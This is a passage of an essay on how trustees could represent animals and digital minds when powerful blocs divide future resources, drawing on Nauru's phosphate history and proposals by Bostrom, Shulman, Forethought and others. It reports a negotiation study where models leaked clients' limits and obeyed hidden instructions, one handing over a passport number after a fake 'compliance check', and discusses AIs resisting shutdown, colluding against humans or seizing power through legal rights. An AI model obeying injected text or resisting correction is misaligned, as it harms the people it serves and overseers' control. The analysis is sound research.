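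The three-fifths clause gave the slaveholding states no duty to act for the people it counted. Australia, Britain and New Zealand formally accepted such a duty in Nauru, a Pacific island of about eight square miles, which they governed after the First World War under a League of Nations mandate and later under the United Nations' trusteeship system. Much of the island was high-grade phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser.

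According to a text in NZETC, an online New Zealand archive, the three governments' agreement gave the phosphate to a board of commissioners. The board had to meet the three countries' agricultural needs at a fixed price before selling any surplus for the best price it could get. The sales also paid for running the island. So the trustees were also the main customers, and their farmers gained whenever the wards' only asset sold cheaply.

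By 1965 the Nauruans knew that Australian and New Zealand buyers were paying considerably less than the world price, according to the United Nations' *Report on Nauru* (1965). The islanders received royalties of 3 shillings and 8 pence a ton, and about another 11 shillings a ton paid for the administration. They asked for royalties of 20 shillings, then came down to 14 shillings and 8 pence. Australia offered 7 shillings.

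The islanders also wanted slower mining, to make the phosphate last. Australia replied that faster mining would serve them better, because their long-term fund would grow sooner and eventually reach £20 million. This may have been sound financial advice, but faster mining would also have brought Australian farmers cheap phosphate sooner, and the Nauruans had no way to tell which reason lay behind the advice.

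Even so, the United Nations mission found free schools, good hospitals and almost no poverty among the islanders. A trustee had more than met a floor of basic needs while its own farmers took much of the surplus. That floor also left out what the Nauruans cared about most. Australia offered to resettle them on Curtis Island, off Queensland, with houses, water and electricity, at a cost of about £10 million. They refused because they would have had to become Australian citizens, and they wanted to remain a separate people. The mission still opposed abandoning the idea of resettlement, because it doubted that the whole population would want to stay on a mined-out island. Nauru became independent in 1968, and its people still live there.

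In 1989 Nauru sued Australia over land mined before Nauru's independence (International Court of Justice, 1993). Australia argued, among other things, that the Nauruans had given up their claims before independence. The judges found no waiver, explicit or implicit (International Court of Justice, *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru*, 1992). They allowed the case to go ahead by nine votes to four but refused to hear a claim to the phosphate commissioners' overseas assets, according to the court's summary of the judgment.

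The court never decided whether Australia had done wrong, because the two countries settled. Under the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993), Australia promised Nauru 107 million Australian dollars, 57 million within about a year and the rest over twenty years. Australia denied any responsibility for restoring the land. Nauru gave up all further claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand over their administration and the mining.

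### Keeping the trustee loyal

In both histories, the people with power over the wards' interests did better when the wards did worse. The most important safeguard is therefore to bar anyone who would be richer or stronger if C got fewer units from serving as C's trustee. That rules out both blocs, and it also rules out letting a company vote for the minds it runs, even if it sincerely believes in their rights.

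A trustee with no direct stake may still depend on someone who has one, as critics of the asbestos representatives pointed out. The trustee's salary and research budget should come from a fund that A and B cannot cut once the talks begin, and a body with no share in the 100 units should appoint the trustee. Such a body may be hard to find when the settlement covers the whole long-term future, because nearly everyone alive belongs to some bloc or hopes to benefit from one. Choosing by lot from a list of qualified candidates would at least stop A and B from picking the trustee who wants to clear the forest.

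Trustees should also publish their reasons for consenting, the evidence they relied on and a list of who else gains. If the commissioners had had to publish the world price beside their own every year, the islanders could have argued for higher royalties much more easily. Trustees would have to withhold some reasons until after the signing, since a trustee who reveals too early how little C could accept will probably be offered no more than that.

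Nauru got its settlement because its people eventually had a government of their own, a court willing to hear them and claims that nobody had signed away. A trustee should therefore have no power to waive the wards' right to sue over the trustee's own conduct. But A and B, like the asbestos companies, want a final settlement, and they will concede less if C's members can reopen the whole division later. A reasonable compromise would let wards claim compensation from a disloyal trustee, and from any bloc that colluded, without undoing the division.

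Later review also comes too late to prevent some harm. Nauru sued 21 years after independence, when mining had already stripped much of the island. Animals cannot review a settlement, so independent groups would need the right to sue on their behalf. Digital minds could review one themselves, but their verdict would mean little if the defendants had designed them to be satisfied with the settlement.

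### Could an AI system do the job?

An AI trustee could read every page of a treaty that a human trustee would have to skim, and it would not have to retire or die before the treaty's consequences arrived. But its loyalty would be at least as doubtful as a person's. If a company in bloc A trained it, it might favour A in ways that would be hard to detect. A system trained to deny that AI systems have interests would also be a poor advocate for digital minds. If the system had interests of its own, it might negotiate for those instead of for the interests it was appointed to represent.

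*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI systems negotiate faithfully for a client. It sets each of 252 everyday situations, such as a disputed bill or the sale of a used item, against seven tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. The client is a simple program that sets a limit below which the AI must never settle, specifies which offers need approval first, and raises the limit partway through in 30 per cent of the situations. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal is possible and the AI should walk away.

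The other side is also a program with fixed rules. If the AI discloses its client's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and doesn't change its offer. The AI succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without breaking the client's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. Liu reports separately on honesty and on whether the AI pursued the remedies open to it.

Liu wrote a simple program to negotiate carefully. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time and, on average, captured 70 per cent of the possible gain above the client's limit. Adding one sentence that disclosed the limit reduced the gain to nothing. Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They succeeded in between 6 and 75 per cent of scenarios.

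Models that closed more deals generally also served their clients better, but 48 per cent of all agreements broke at least one duty, as did 18 per cent of the best model's agreements. In one dispute over an internet bill, a model asked for a credit of $165 but revealed that its client would accept $145, and the client got $145. When a client raised the limit partway through, 13 per cent of the agreements met only the old limit.

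The models also obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5 to 57 per cent of the scenarios that contained them. One model handed over its client's passport number and address because a message included a fake "compliance check". This matters for C because A and B would write most of the text an AI trustee had to read.

These success rates probably understate what AI systems can now do. Liu left out the leading commercial models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in models where it was optional. The opposing program also exploited mistakes more aggressively than most current AI negotiators do. But a signed agreement would be no better as evidence of loyalty if the model were better, because a trustee who accepted one unit for C would also have reached an agreement.

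The result on disclosure also applies to the mandate. If the law requires the trustee to refuse anything below 30 units, and everyone knows it, A and B have little reason to offer 31. So whoever writes a public floor should set it at what they hope C will get, up to the most the blocs would accept, and keep any lower figure secret.

In Liu's test, the AI could ask its client for approval whenever it was unsure, though asking used up a turn. C's trustee has no client to ask, so the checks have to come before the appointment. Assessors could put an AI candidate through thousands of practice negotiations with planted bribes and hidden instructions, which no human candidate would sit through. This would show whether it held to a floor of 30 units, but assessors could not grade its judgement about the frogs, because nobody knows the right answer.

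## What do proposals for sharing resources with digital minds and animals provide?

Even a perfectly loyal trustee would need something specific to ask for. Writers on the long-term future have proposed several ways to share resources among humans, animals and digital minds, but most of these proposals cover the size of each share in more detail than how C would get one. It is useful to compare proposals by what they would give C, which could be a hearing, a vote, a consent right, property, or only the goodwill of those with power.

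### Shares that follow power

In Tomasik's example of the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, wild animals gain because the welfarists hold half the power. Tomasik also works out a case in which the welfarists have much less power, with a 20 per cent chance of winning outright, so fighting is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. If a compromise gives the welfarists *w*, the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100, so the ecologists' payoff falls slowly with their first concessions.

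Nash's rule then gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. If the two sides were equally strong, it would give them about 61 and 63, and if the welfarists had no chance of winning, it would give them nothing, even though the insects suffer just as much in all three cases.

Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not settle early for too little. But A and B could sign a settlement before advocates for the animals have much bargaining power.

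A compromise can also create an institution. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer. Campaigners want a ban, and after a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots get something like a hearing, but only because humans who cared about them had enough influence to worry the company.

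### Trade between people who want different things

Forethought describes a future in which most people want a fairly ordinary good life, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, which would give each side nearly everything it wanted.

The same idea could be used to divide space into layers. Suppose A's people value Earth and its neighbourhood at 90 and everything further away at 10, while B's people do the reverse. Each side gets 50 if they split both regions evenly, but 90 if A takes the near region and B takes the far one.

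Animals might do less well under this arrangement, because nearly all of them would live in the near region, under whoever felt most strongly about keeping life there as it is. Layers also don't settle disputes over a single place, such as a forest that some people love and others regard as a mass of suffering.

Trade works badly when people with different views each want as much as possible of the same thing. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob agree that spiritual worship matters, but they worship different gods, so neither has much to offer the other. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, would be a better trading partner for either of them.

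All these traders already hold something that others want. Forethought points out that societies gave up much of their cruelty and discrimination because the victims could persuade, protest and strike. The chickens that humans kill, about 200 million each day, can do none of these things, and a company could design digital minds never to complain.

Wards therefore need sympathisers among the traders, and concentrated power makes it less likely that they will have any. Suppose one person in a thousand cares enough about wild animals to bargain for them. A settlement among a million people would include about a thousand of them. A settlement among 100 people chosen at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one, though the leaders of blocs are not chosen at random.

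Making the traders richer may not help much either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return, although most of them can have few unmet personal needs.

Sympathisers also attract threats, as Bob found when Alice threatened to mistreat animals. Forethought calculates how much harm a few such threats could do if carried out. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go into making things as bad as possible. If a unit of bad matters only as much as a unit of good, the future loses 2 per cent of its value, because 99 units of good minus 1 of bad leaves 98. If a unit of bad matters 100 times as much, the total is 99 minus 100, and the future is worse than nothing. A trustee for C might therefore prioritise a ban on such threats over a larger share. However, Forethought is unsure whether the parties would accept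 a legal ban or whether it would last.

### A sliver for humanity

A total utilitarian would probably want the distant galaxies for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they think digital minds could qualify in many ways. For example, one might run thousands of times faster than a human brain and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

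A digital mind might also have better experiences. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar being, the "utility monster", to object to utilitarianism, which seems to demand that everyone else be sacrificed to it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that most other moral views face a milder form of this problem. Suppose bloc B has a basic-income fund with just enough money to support 100 million humans. If 900 million digital minds also qualify on equal terms, each recipient gets a tenth of what a human needs to live, though that may be plenty for a digital mind.

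Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider the third policy about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. An ordinary human might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as the first, because advanced technology would make even 0.01 per cent an astronomical fortune.

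Under the third policy, blocs A and B would share 0.01 units and C would keep 99.99, far more than the maximum of 50 it can get when satisfaction is linear. Suppose 0.005 units would leave A 90 per cent satisfied, and a war would give the winner everything that survived and the loser nothing. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth at most 60 per cent satisfaction, so A should prefer the 0.005 units. But A would refuse them if a war were certain to leave it with 30 units.

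The leaders of a bloc may also be harder to satisfy than an ordinary human. Forethought mentions people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or more galactic works of art than a rival has. Such people would find 0.005 units insultingly small.

In their *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman list several possible minimums for humans, and say that the case for each is weaker than for the one before: everyone should have access to a fantastically good life; everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent in total; and humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. They say that animals "should also be helped", but name no figure for them.

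Under the 99.99 per cent policy, humans would become something like wards, because nearly all power could pass to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect the humans' share and will design later generations to want the same. Humans would keep their property only through the goodwill of much stronger beings. C would be in the same position today if A and B let it own 15 units that nobody else would defend.

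### Copying and the ballot

Giving digital minds votes raises a separate difficulty, because they are so easy to copy. Suppose the law gives every digital mind a vote, and 100 million people in bloc B vote on whether to sell the 15 units that a trustee holds for C, with 45 million in favour and 55 million against. If a company that wants the sale runs 10,000,001 copies of a digital mind that agrees with it, the sale passes by one vote.

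Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. One option they mention is to make anyone who creates copies share their vote with the copies. The 10,000,001 copies would then have one vote between them, and the sale would fail by nearly 10 million votes.

Making the copies share one vote stops the company from buying the result, but it could be very unfair to them. After fifty years of separate lives, they might agree on hardly anything, and each would have a ten-millionth of a vote on laws that could decide whether it was deleted.

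If digital minds elected a fixed 20 members of a 100-seat assembly, copying could not give them a majority over humans, but it could still decide who filled those 20 seats. Suppose there are 10 million digital voters, and a company owns and runs one million of them. By making copies until it had 9,000,001, the company could outvote the other nine million and win all 20 seats under majority voting.

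Any system of votes for digital minds therefore seems to need limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas, or a bond that creators must post to cover a new mind's needs. The bond would do more for the mind than a vote would, because the mind would start life with something like property.

Such limits need not imply that digital minds matter less. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But they accept that there may be practical reasons for the law to treat such beings differently, for example by limiting the political power of illegally made copies.

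### A spokesperson inside the company

For the AI systems that exist now, Bostrom and Shulman ask for much less. They note that these systems, like most animals, generally cannot argue for whatever interests they may have, and so depend on human advocates. They therefore propose that at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to study the ethics of digital minds and represent their interests. This could be part of one employee's job at first, followed by more resources and independence, and eventually by government regulation.

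The role gives the representative only a chance to be heard, and the person who grants it also pays the representative's salary. A representative who told an AI company to stop a profitable form of training would be in a weaker position than the asbestos representatives, who could at least appeal to a judge.

*Propositions* also proposes two rights of refusal. An AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. Before anyone permanently alters a digital mind, an earlier saved version of it could examine the effects of the change and veto it. The second right comes closest in these proposals to a consent right, and would make it harder for an owner to train away a mind's objections. Neither right extends to a treaty between A and B. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that consent is a poor safeguard where makers have engineered it, or where one unusually compliant mind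 can copy itself until the copies form an exploited underclass.

They would also keep enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, and suggest a storage budget of perhaps 0.1 per cent of the cost of running an AI, which would be $1 million for a company that spends $1 billion running its models. This would let a later, more generous society compensate the AIs for safety restrictions or for work they did, though it gives them no power now.

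AI agents have drafted rules for a stronger office. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a study of such drafts, records a clause that creates an elected "Vulnerability Ombudsman" who can receive complaints and issue temporary injunctions to protect agents at risk. These powers resemble those of Hungary's former ombudsman. But the copying problem returns if the agents elect the ombudsman, because a company with enough copies could choose the official meant to restrain it.

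### An AI that counts every sentient being

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of doing what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes including every sentient being. The AI would model each mind in detail, work out what the model would want after similar improvements, and act on the wishes that were compatible with each other. It would do this for squirrels as well as people, and would change only the models, not the animals themselves.

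Moret reports two arguments that human concern for animals is enough. Yudkowsky argues that if animals ought to count, humans who had reflected for long enough would want them to, so animals need not be included separately. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people's preferences already include animals' well-being. He also doubts that humans should build an AI that cares about animals more than humans do.

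In reply, Moret imagines an AI that consulted only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. With enough reflection the chief executive might come to care about everybody equally, but few other people would want their future to depend on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on human reflection, given what humans do to them on farms for taste. I find this persuasive as an argument about risk, though it doesn't show that human reflection would go badly for animals.

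Yudkowsky also worries that wild animals' wishes are so unlike ours that they might lead to a terrible outcome. Some animals want to hunt, for instance. Moret answers that the victims' wishes would count too, and that escaping extreme suffering is probably the strongest desire any sentient being can have.

Under Moret's scheme, the AI serves the beings alive at each moment and recalculates as new ones arrive. Moret rejects the alternative of serving everyone who would exist after the AI's next action, because the AI could then create huge numbers of minds with wishes that were trivial to satisfy. But the chosen rule gives people born in three centuries no direct weight today. If the beings alive now wanted the AI to use up the nearest resources, people born later could not get them back.

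This proposal gives animals more than any other proposal does, because a pig's wishes would directly affect the outcome, much as a vote would. The size of that effect depends on how much weight each being's wishes receive. Moret would include any being with a realistic chance of being sentient, and if all of them were weighted equally, insects would outweigh everyone else.

Somebody would also have to choose to build an AI this way and make it powerful enough to carry out the result. Blocs A and B have little reason to do so if they care only about themselves. Moret concedes that pressing for it might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. An AI that tried to include digital minds but misjudged their suffering could be worse still, because it might create a great many of them.

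### Property for minds that can trade

Capable digital minds might depend less on goodwill if they could hold rights themselves. Mainly to protect humans, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AIs should, like companies, be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, and so has reason to switch off or reprogram the first. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. The two are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

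Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment would not deter an AI that expects to be switched off anyway, because it has little more to lose. They say a right not to be switched off would not work either, because humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew more capable, and because it helps one side only at the expense of the other.

Trade helps both sides. Humans might supply computing power, for example, and an AI might supply the cure for a cancer. Suppose disabling the other side would bring a single gain of 50, while peaceful trade brings each side 5 a year. Peace is then the better choice if trade lasts more than ten years. A contract could not prevent the attack, because the disabled side would be unable to sue afterwards. Peace has to depend instead on the trade that an attacker would lose, which works like a bypass cost.

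This argument for AI rights depends on what the AI can offer, so it does nothing for animals. The abstract of an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* says that giving AIs the protection from needless harm that some animals have would do little for human safety. Salib and Goldstein also define the relevant AIs by ability, not consciousness. A system with no experiences could therefore own a fortune while a simpler one that suffered owned nothing. This boundary is close to Gauthier's, except that it would include some AIs.

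Even capable minds might not get much from being free to make contracts. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiply until their wages only just cover the cost of running them, those wages may be too low for humans or older digital minds to live on. Owners would also have a reason to keep deleting old minds and replacing them with newer ones.

*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a partial remedy by proposing that an AI legally own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Its former owner could then no longer delete it at will. But an old AI with free computing power and no customers would still need money for electricity.

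### Should an AI be a legal person?

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that most legal systems recognise two kinds of person. Natural persons are human beings, and juridical persons are other entities to which the law gives certain rights and duties, such as companies. A state could create a third kind for AI systems, and other states would probably recognise it. Such a person could have the right to own property but not to vote.

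Some people oppose legal personhood for AI, partly because they worry it would obscure human responsibility. For example, a company whose AI caused a disaster might blame the AI, a legal person with no money to pay the victims. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), several American states have considered bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

Another objection is that rights could help an AI to seize power, because an AI that can own computers, hire people and sue its former owner starts from a much stronger position than one that cannot. The counterargument is that an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to deceive people or rebel. Both could be true, and which effect is larger would depend on how much the AI wanted and how much it could get by trading.

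*Against Coercion* asks why an AI would not use its legal protection to prepare a takeover in secret. It predicts that several advanced AIs will exist in different countries, and argues that each will want the law to protect it from the others. This shared interest might well keep the AIs from attacking one another, but they could still agree to divide what humans hold, just as two of three parties can agree to divide everything between themselves and leave out the third.

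*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) seeks to make AI rights compatible with safety through due process and the balancing of rights. An owner might have to give reasons to an independent judge before switching off a digital mind. In an emergency, the owner would presumably have to act first and explain later, so this requirement would best protect the mind against shutdowns that were merely convenient.

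A trustee could meet some of these objections. If human trustees held 15 units for digital minds and spent the income on their welfare, the minds could not use the money to buy weapons or hire guards, and a named person would be accountable for every decision. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that compensation for AIs may be easier to pay once strict safety measures are unnecessary, and trustees could hold it until then. But the minds would depend on the trustees' loyalty. The minds would also have less reason to keep the peace, since Salib and Goldstein's argument works best for an AI that can use its own money for its own goals.

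### Who asks for the animals' share?

The proposals differ most in how they treat the two groups of wards that already exist or may soon exist.

| Proposal | What digital minds get | What animals get |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's compromise | The goodwill of humans with power | The same |
| Forethought's trade between value systems | The goodwill of people with something to trade | The same |
| Shulman and Bostrom's 99.99 per cent policy | Most resources | No stated share |
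| Bostrom and Shulman's representative | A hearing inside the company | Nothing new |
| Moret's extrapolation | Direct weight, once they exist | Direct weight |
| Salib and Goldstein's private rights | Property and contracts, if they are capable enough | Nothing new |

Some newer arguments for including digital minds would not change the status of animals. *Artificial Persons* bases political personhood on higher cognitive faculties and objects to also requiring sentience. On that basis, a digital mind that feels nothing could become a fellow citizen, but a pig could not, even though it clearly feels pain.

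Animals could own property through a trustee. States already treat companies as legal persons, and New Zealand lets the Whanganui River own part of its own bed. A state could similarly let a trustee hold a forest for the frogs that live there.

That trustee should not also act for digital minds. Suppose a unit of energy does 10,000 times as much good for super-beneficiaries as for pigs. A joint trustee who wanted to maximize total welfare would then give every unit to the super-beneficiaries, even while loyally serving C as a whole. American courts required separate representation for present and future asbestos claimants because of a much milder conflict of interest.

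A separate trustee for animals would need to ask for very little. If 0.01 per cent of all accessible resources would be a fortune for humanity, it would also be more than enough to give every animal now alive a good life.

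## Why would powerful parties give a trustee real power, and would it last?

Blocs A and B could refuse even a request as small as that one. A consent right, a reserve or a floor raises C's share only if ignoring it is costly, and the parties best able to make it costly are A and B themselves. This leads to an argument that trustees can never make a difference of their own:

1. A trustee changes what A and B give C only if ignoring the trustee would cost them something.
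2. Either A and B impose that cost on themselves, or some other power imposes it on them.
3. If A and B impose it on themselves, they had already chosen to give C something.
4. If another power imposes it, C already had a strong ally.
5. So a trustee carries weight that others supply and creates none.

The Roman satirist Juvenal thought it useless to set guards over a wife, because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, points out that a second set of guards would need a third, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He also distinguishes the game that the rules describe from the "true game", in which players can break the rules if it benefits them. Under Nash's rule, a consent right gives C 16.7 units only if A and B follow the rules. In the true game they can sign without the trustee, and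 unless somebody stops them they will go back to 55 and 45.

Constitutional lawyers face the same difficulty. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) argues that saying courts make a constitution binding, as lawyers often do, leaves open why, in another scholar's words, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign who could repeal the law was not bound by it. James Madison, who did much to design the American constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority.

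The argument is right that a trustee brings no force to the talks. It is weaker in assuming that what A and B are willing to give is settled before the trustee arrives. In practice, people's willingness to give depends on when someone asks them, who else is giving and what they have heard, and a grant can remain in place after that willingness fades.

### Before anyone knows who will be strong

A bloc that might lose has a reason to want protection for losers. A 2026 online discussion, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Neither knows which of them will be ahead once AI matches human abilities, so both would gain from an early deal that secures each a minimum of future influence.

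Suppose A and B have even chances of winning, the winner takes all 100 units if there is no deal, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units. The gamble is then worth 5 to each, the same as 25 units for certain. If they agree beforehand that the winner will leave the loser 20 units, the expected value to each rises to 6.7. Both should sign, and both should want somebody with real power to enforce the deal, since the winner will be tempted to keep the 20 units.

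But this insurance protects only the parties who take it out. If the winner also had to leave 20 units for C, each bloc's average would be 6.1. That is still better than the gamble, but A and B would do better by leaving C out. They would include C only if each was unsure what form its own defeat might take, and so wrote the rule to cover any group unable to defend its share. For example, if A's citizens thought their descendants might live as digital minds under somebody else's control, they would want a trustee for digital minds. The same reasoning wouldn't lead them to want a trustee for animals, because they don't expect to become animals.

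So early grants can help digital minds and future people, but hardly animals. They also require parties that are truly uncertain who will win and dislike risk. The winner then has to keep its promise once it knows it has won. Levinson recalls that the Federalist Party, on its way out of office in 1801, tried to entrench itself in the American courts. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the law behind this, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission. Jefferson's party had never agreed to the arrangement, whereas A and B would have agreed to theirs, but the winner would have much the same temptation to undo it.

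One participant in the discussion would go further and have the two countries build a single superintelligent AI aligned to "the good", partly to avoid war, threats and a wasteful race for resources in space. The wards' protection would then depend on whether the countries' idea of the good included them, so a trustee would need to be present when the countries defined it.

### Giving if the others give

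The blog post *Moral public goods* describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Every noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but none cares enough to give alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as anything that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. It argues that people who care only somewhat about such goods may still gain a great deal by funding them together.

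Suppose 1,000 companies in A and B each control 0.1 units, and each values a unit for C as much as 0.01 units for itself. If one company alone gives C 0.01 units, it values the gift at only a hundredth of what it gave. If all 1,000 give 0.01 units, C receives 10 units, which each company values at 0.1 units, ten times what it gave.

A trustee could collect the pledges, hold them until enough companies had joined and check that everyone paid. None of these companies had already chosen to give, and none would have without a coordinator, so the argument against trustees fails here even though the trustee uses no force. However, the coordinator need not be a trustee. *Moral public goods* treats the example as a case for state redistribution, since nobles and peasants alike could prefer a tax to no tax.

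The reply works best where many separate people or companies hold the resources. If A and B each act as one body, giving 5 units each makes sense only if both value a unit for C at more than half a unit of their own, a condition similar to the one Schwaninger's two bargainers faced. Joint giving can help any ward, including animals, but even a large group of companies will not give to insects if none of them cares about insects.

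Coordination can also work through protest. Levinson notes that an election gives the public common information about its government, and a signal to rebel if leaders ignore the result. A trustee's public refusal to sign might have a similar effect if many of A's citizens would protest on C's behalf, but only when others did too.

### Negotiators who care less than their voters

Even where voters care about C, they may have a reason to send a negotiator who doesn't. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models two nations that each divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a good that both enjoy, such as lower carbon emissions. A decisive voter in each nation picks a negotiator, and the two negotiators reach the Nash bargaining solution. C's welfare could be the shared good if both blocs care about it.

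In one version, each negotiator also decides what their own nation will contribute if the talks fail. The voter then always gains by picking a negotiator who cares less about the shared good. Such a negotiator would contribute little after a breakdown, so the other side concedes more to avoid one. But both voters reason this way, and the agreement provides less of the shared good than if the voters had negotiated themselves. Both nations can even be worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

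The damage is smaller if the decision returns to the voters when talks fail, because every outcome is then better for both nations than having no talks. But voters may not choose that arrangement. In the model in Segendorff's *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, voters choose how much power to hand over, and they give all of it to negotiators with relatively little interest in the shared good. C's trustee could therefore face a negotiator with no sympathy for it, even if many of A's citizens are sympathetic.

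The rules of a treaty can reverse this incentive. Spycher and Winkler (2020), in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, consider a climate treaty whose members count only a fraction of the damage they do to one another. If a country appoints a "greener" delegate, who regards climate damage as worse, the other members must count more damage to that country, so they cut their emissions further. If members count only half the damage, appointing delegates who regard it as twice as bad cancels the discount.

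When the delegates also decide whether to join, every country joins a sufficiently modest treaty, and because voters choose green delegates, emissions reach the level that is best for the voters as a whole. By contrast, Habla and Winkler find that voters who face an international market in emission permits choose delegates who care less about the environment than they do.

Whether a bloc sends a caring negotiator depends on who has to contribute more as a result. If a caring negotiator makes bloc A contribute more, A will send a tougher one. A treaty could instead tie both blocs' contributions to the combined concern their delegations express, so that A's choice of a caring negotiator would also make bloc B contribute more. But these models assume that everyone knows each delegate's real preferences, and a bloc could easily send someone who only pretends to care.

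Whoever appoints C's trustee can use delegation too. According to *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein 2024), the best contract gives the delegate a small share of any agreement and a high reward if no agreement is reached. Suppose C's trustee has a consent right and earns 1 per cent of C's units, or 0.4 units if the talks collapse. The trustee then earns more from a collapse than from any settlement that gives C less than 40 units. The blocs' fallbacks are 30 and 20, so 10 units remain above the three minimums. Nash's rule splits these equally, which gives C 43.3 units instead of 16.7.

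A and B would never write that contract, so someone else would have to write it, provide the 0.4 units and ensure that the blocs could not settle without the trustee. Clever delegation only multiplies power that the appointing body already has, so the argument against trustees holds on this point. The contract also gives the trustee a reason to wreck the talks, which would leave C with nothing.

### When argument changes what the blocs want

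A trustee who persuades A's leaders that pigs matter has not threatened them or passed on anyone else's threat. If the leaders then give C more, the claim that a trustee matters only when ignoring one would leave them worse off is false.

Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, describes how trusteeship can work in international courts. Alter counts 26 such courts, up from seven in 1985. Governments choose judges for their reputation, let them follow their own judgement and expect them to act for somebody else's benefit. Judges care about that reputation and may accept punishment rather than lose it. Governments sometimes ignore their rulings, but even an ignored ruling can discredit a government's excuses and help people inside the country who want it to change course.

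Alter also draws on the political scientist Giandomenico Majone to explain why governments would choose people they cannot control. A government that wants to save itself work picks an obedient agent, but one that wants others to believe its promises should pick someone whose values visibly differ from its own and leave that person alone, because an official who takes the government's orders would reassure nobody. If A and B want their citizens, other states or later courts to accept the settlement as fair to C, a trustee they control is of little use to them.

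Critics doubt that judges are so independent. The legal scholar Paul Stephan, whom Alter quotes, argues that judges who can lose their posts will avoid upsetting the governments that nominate them. *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (Elsig and Pollack, 2012) tests this view on judicial appointments at the World Trade Organization. Governments can disable a court by blocking appointments, as the United States did to that organisation's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. Alter objects that the critics' theory fits any behaviour, since a judge who pleases a government may be afraid of it or may just agree with it.

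A trustee can persuade only listeners who have some concern it can appeal to and the authority to act on it. The speakers for later groups changed minds in Kochi but apparently not in Dhaka. If blocs choose delegates as Segendorff predicts, they would send people who are hard to persuade. The trustee also can't rely on everyone sharing the same basic values. Forethought points out that almost everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy because these are useful for nearly any goal, so we can learn little from that agreement about what people ultimately care about.

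Still, people sometimes act against their interests because they think they should. Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, argues that powerful groups accept constitutional limits partly because they feel morally obliged to. A trustee whose only power is to be heard can appeal to that sense of obligation. The appeal will help most where the ward's suffering is easy to recognise, as with a confined pig, and least with insects or with digital minds whose makers have trained them to deny having experiences.

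### Grants that outlive their motives

Suppose A and B are feeling generous, so they write C's trustee into a joint constitution and set aside 15 units as C's property. Ten years later, new leaders want the 15 units back. Levinson asks why a constitution should be harder to break than the promise it contains, and collects several mechanisms from social science that can make it harder.

Coordination can help an arrangement last. Once people have settled on a way to resolve disputes, changing it would reopen every quarrel it settled, so even the losers may prefer to keep it. Reciprocity can also help, since parties that expect to take turns in power may both protect independent courts, which each will need when out of office. Both mechanisms could stop A from dismissing the trustee against B's wishes. But C needs protection from A and B agreeing to dismiss the trustee together, and neither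 mechanism does much to prevent that, because no quarrel would reopen and neither party would have betrayed anyone who can retaliate.

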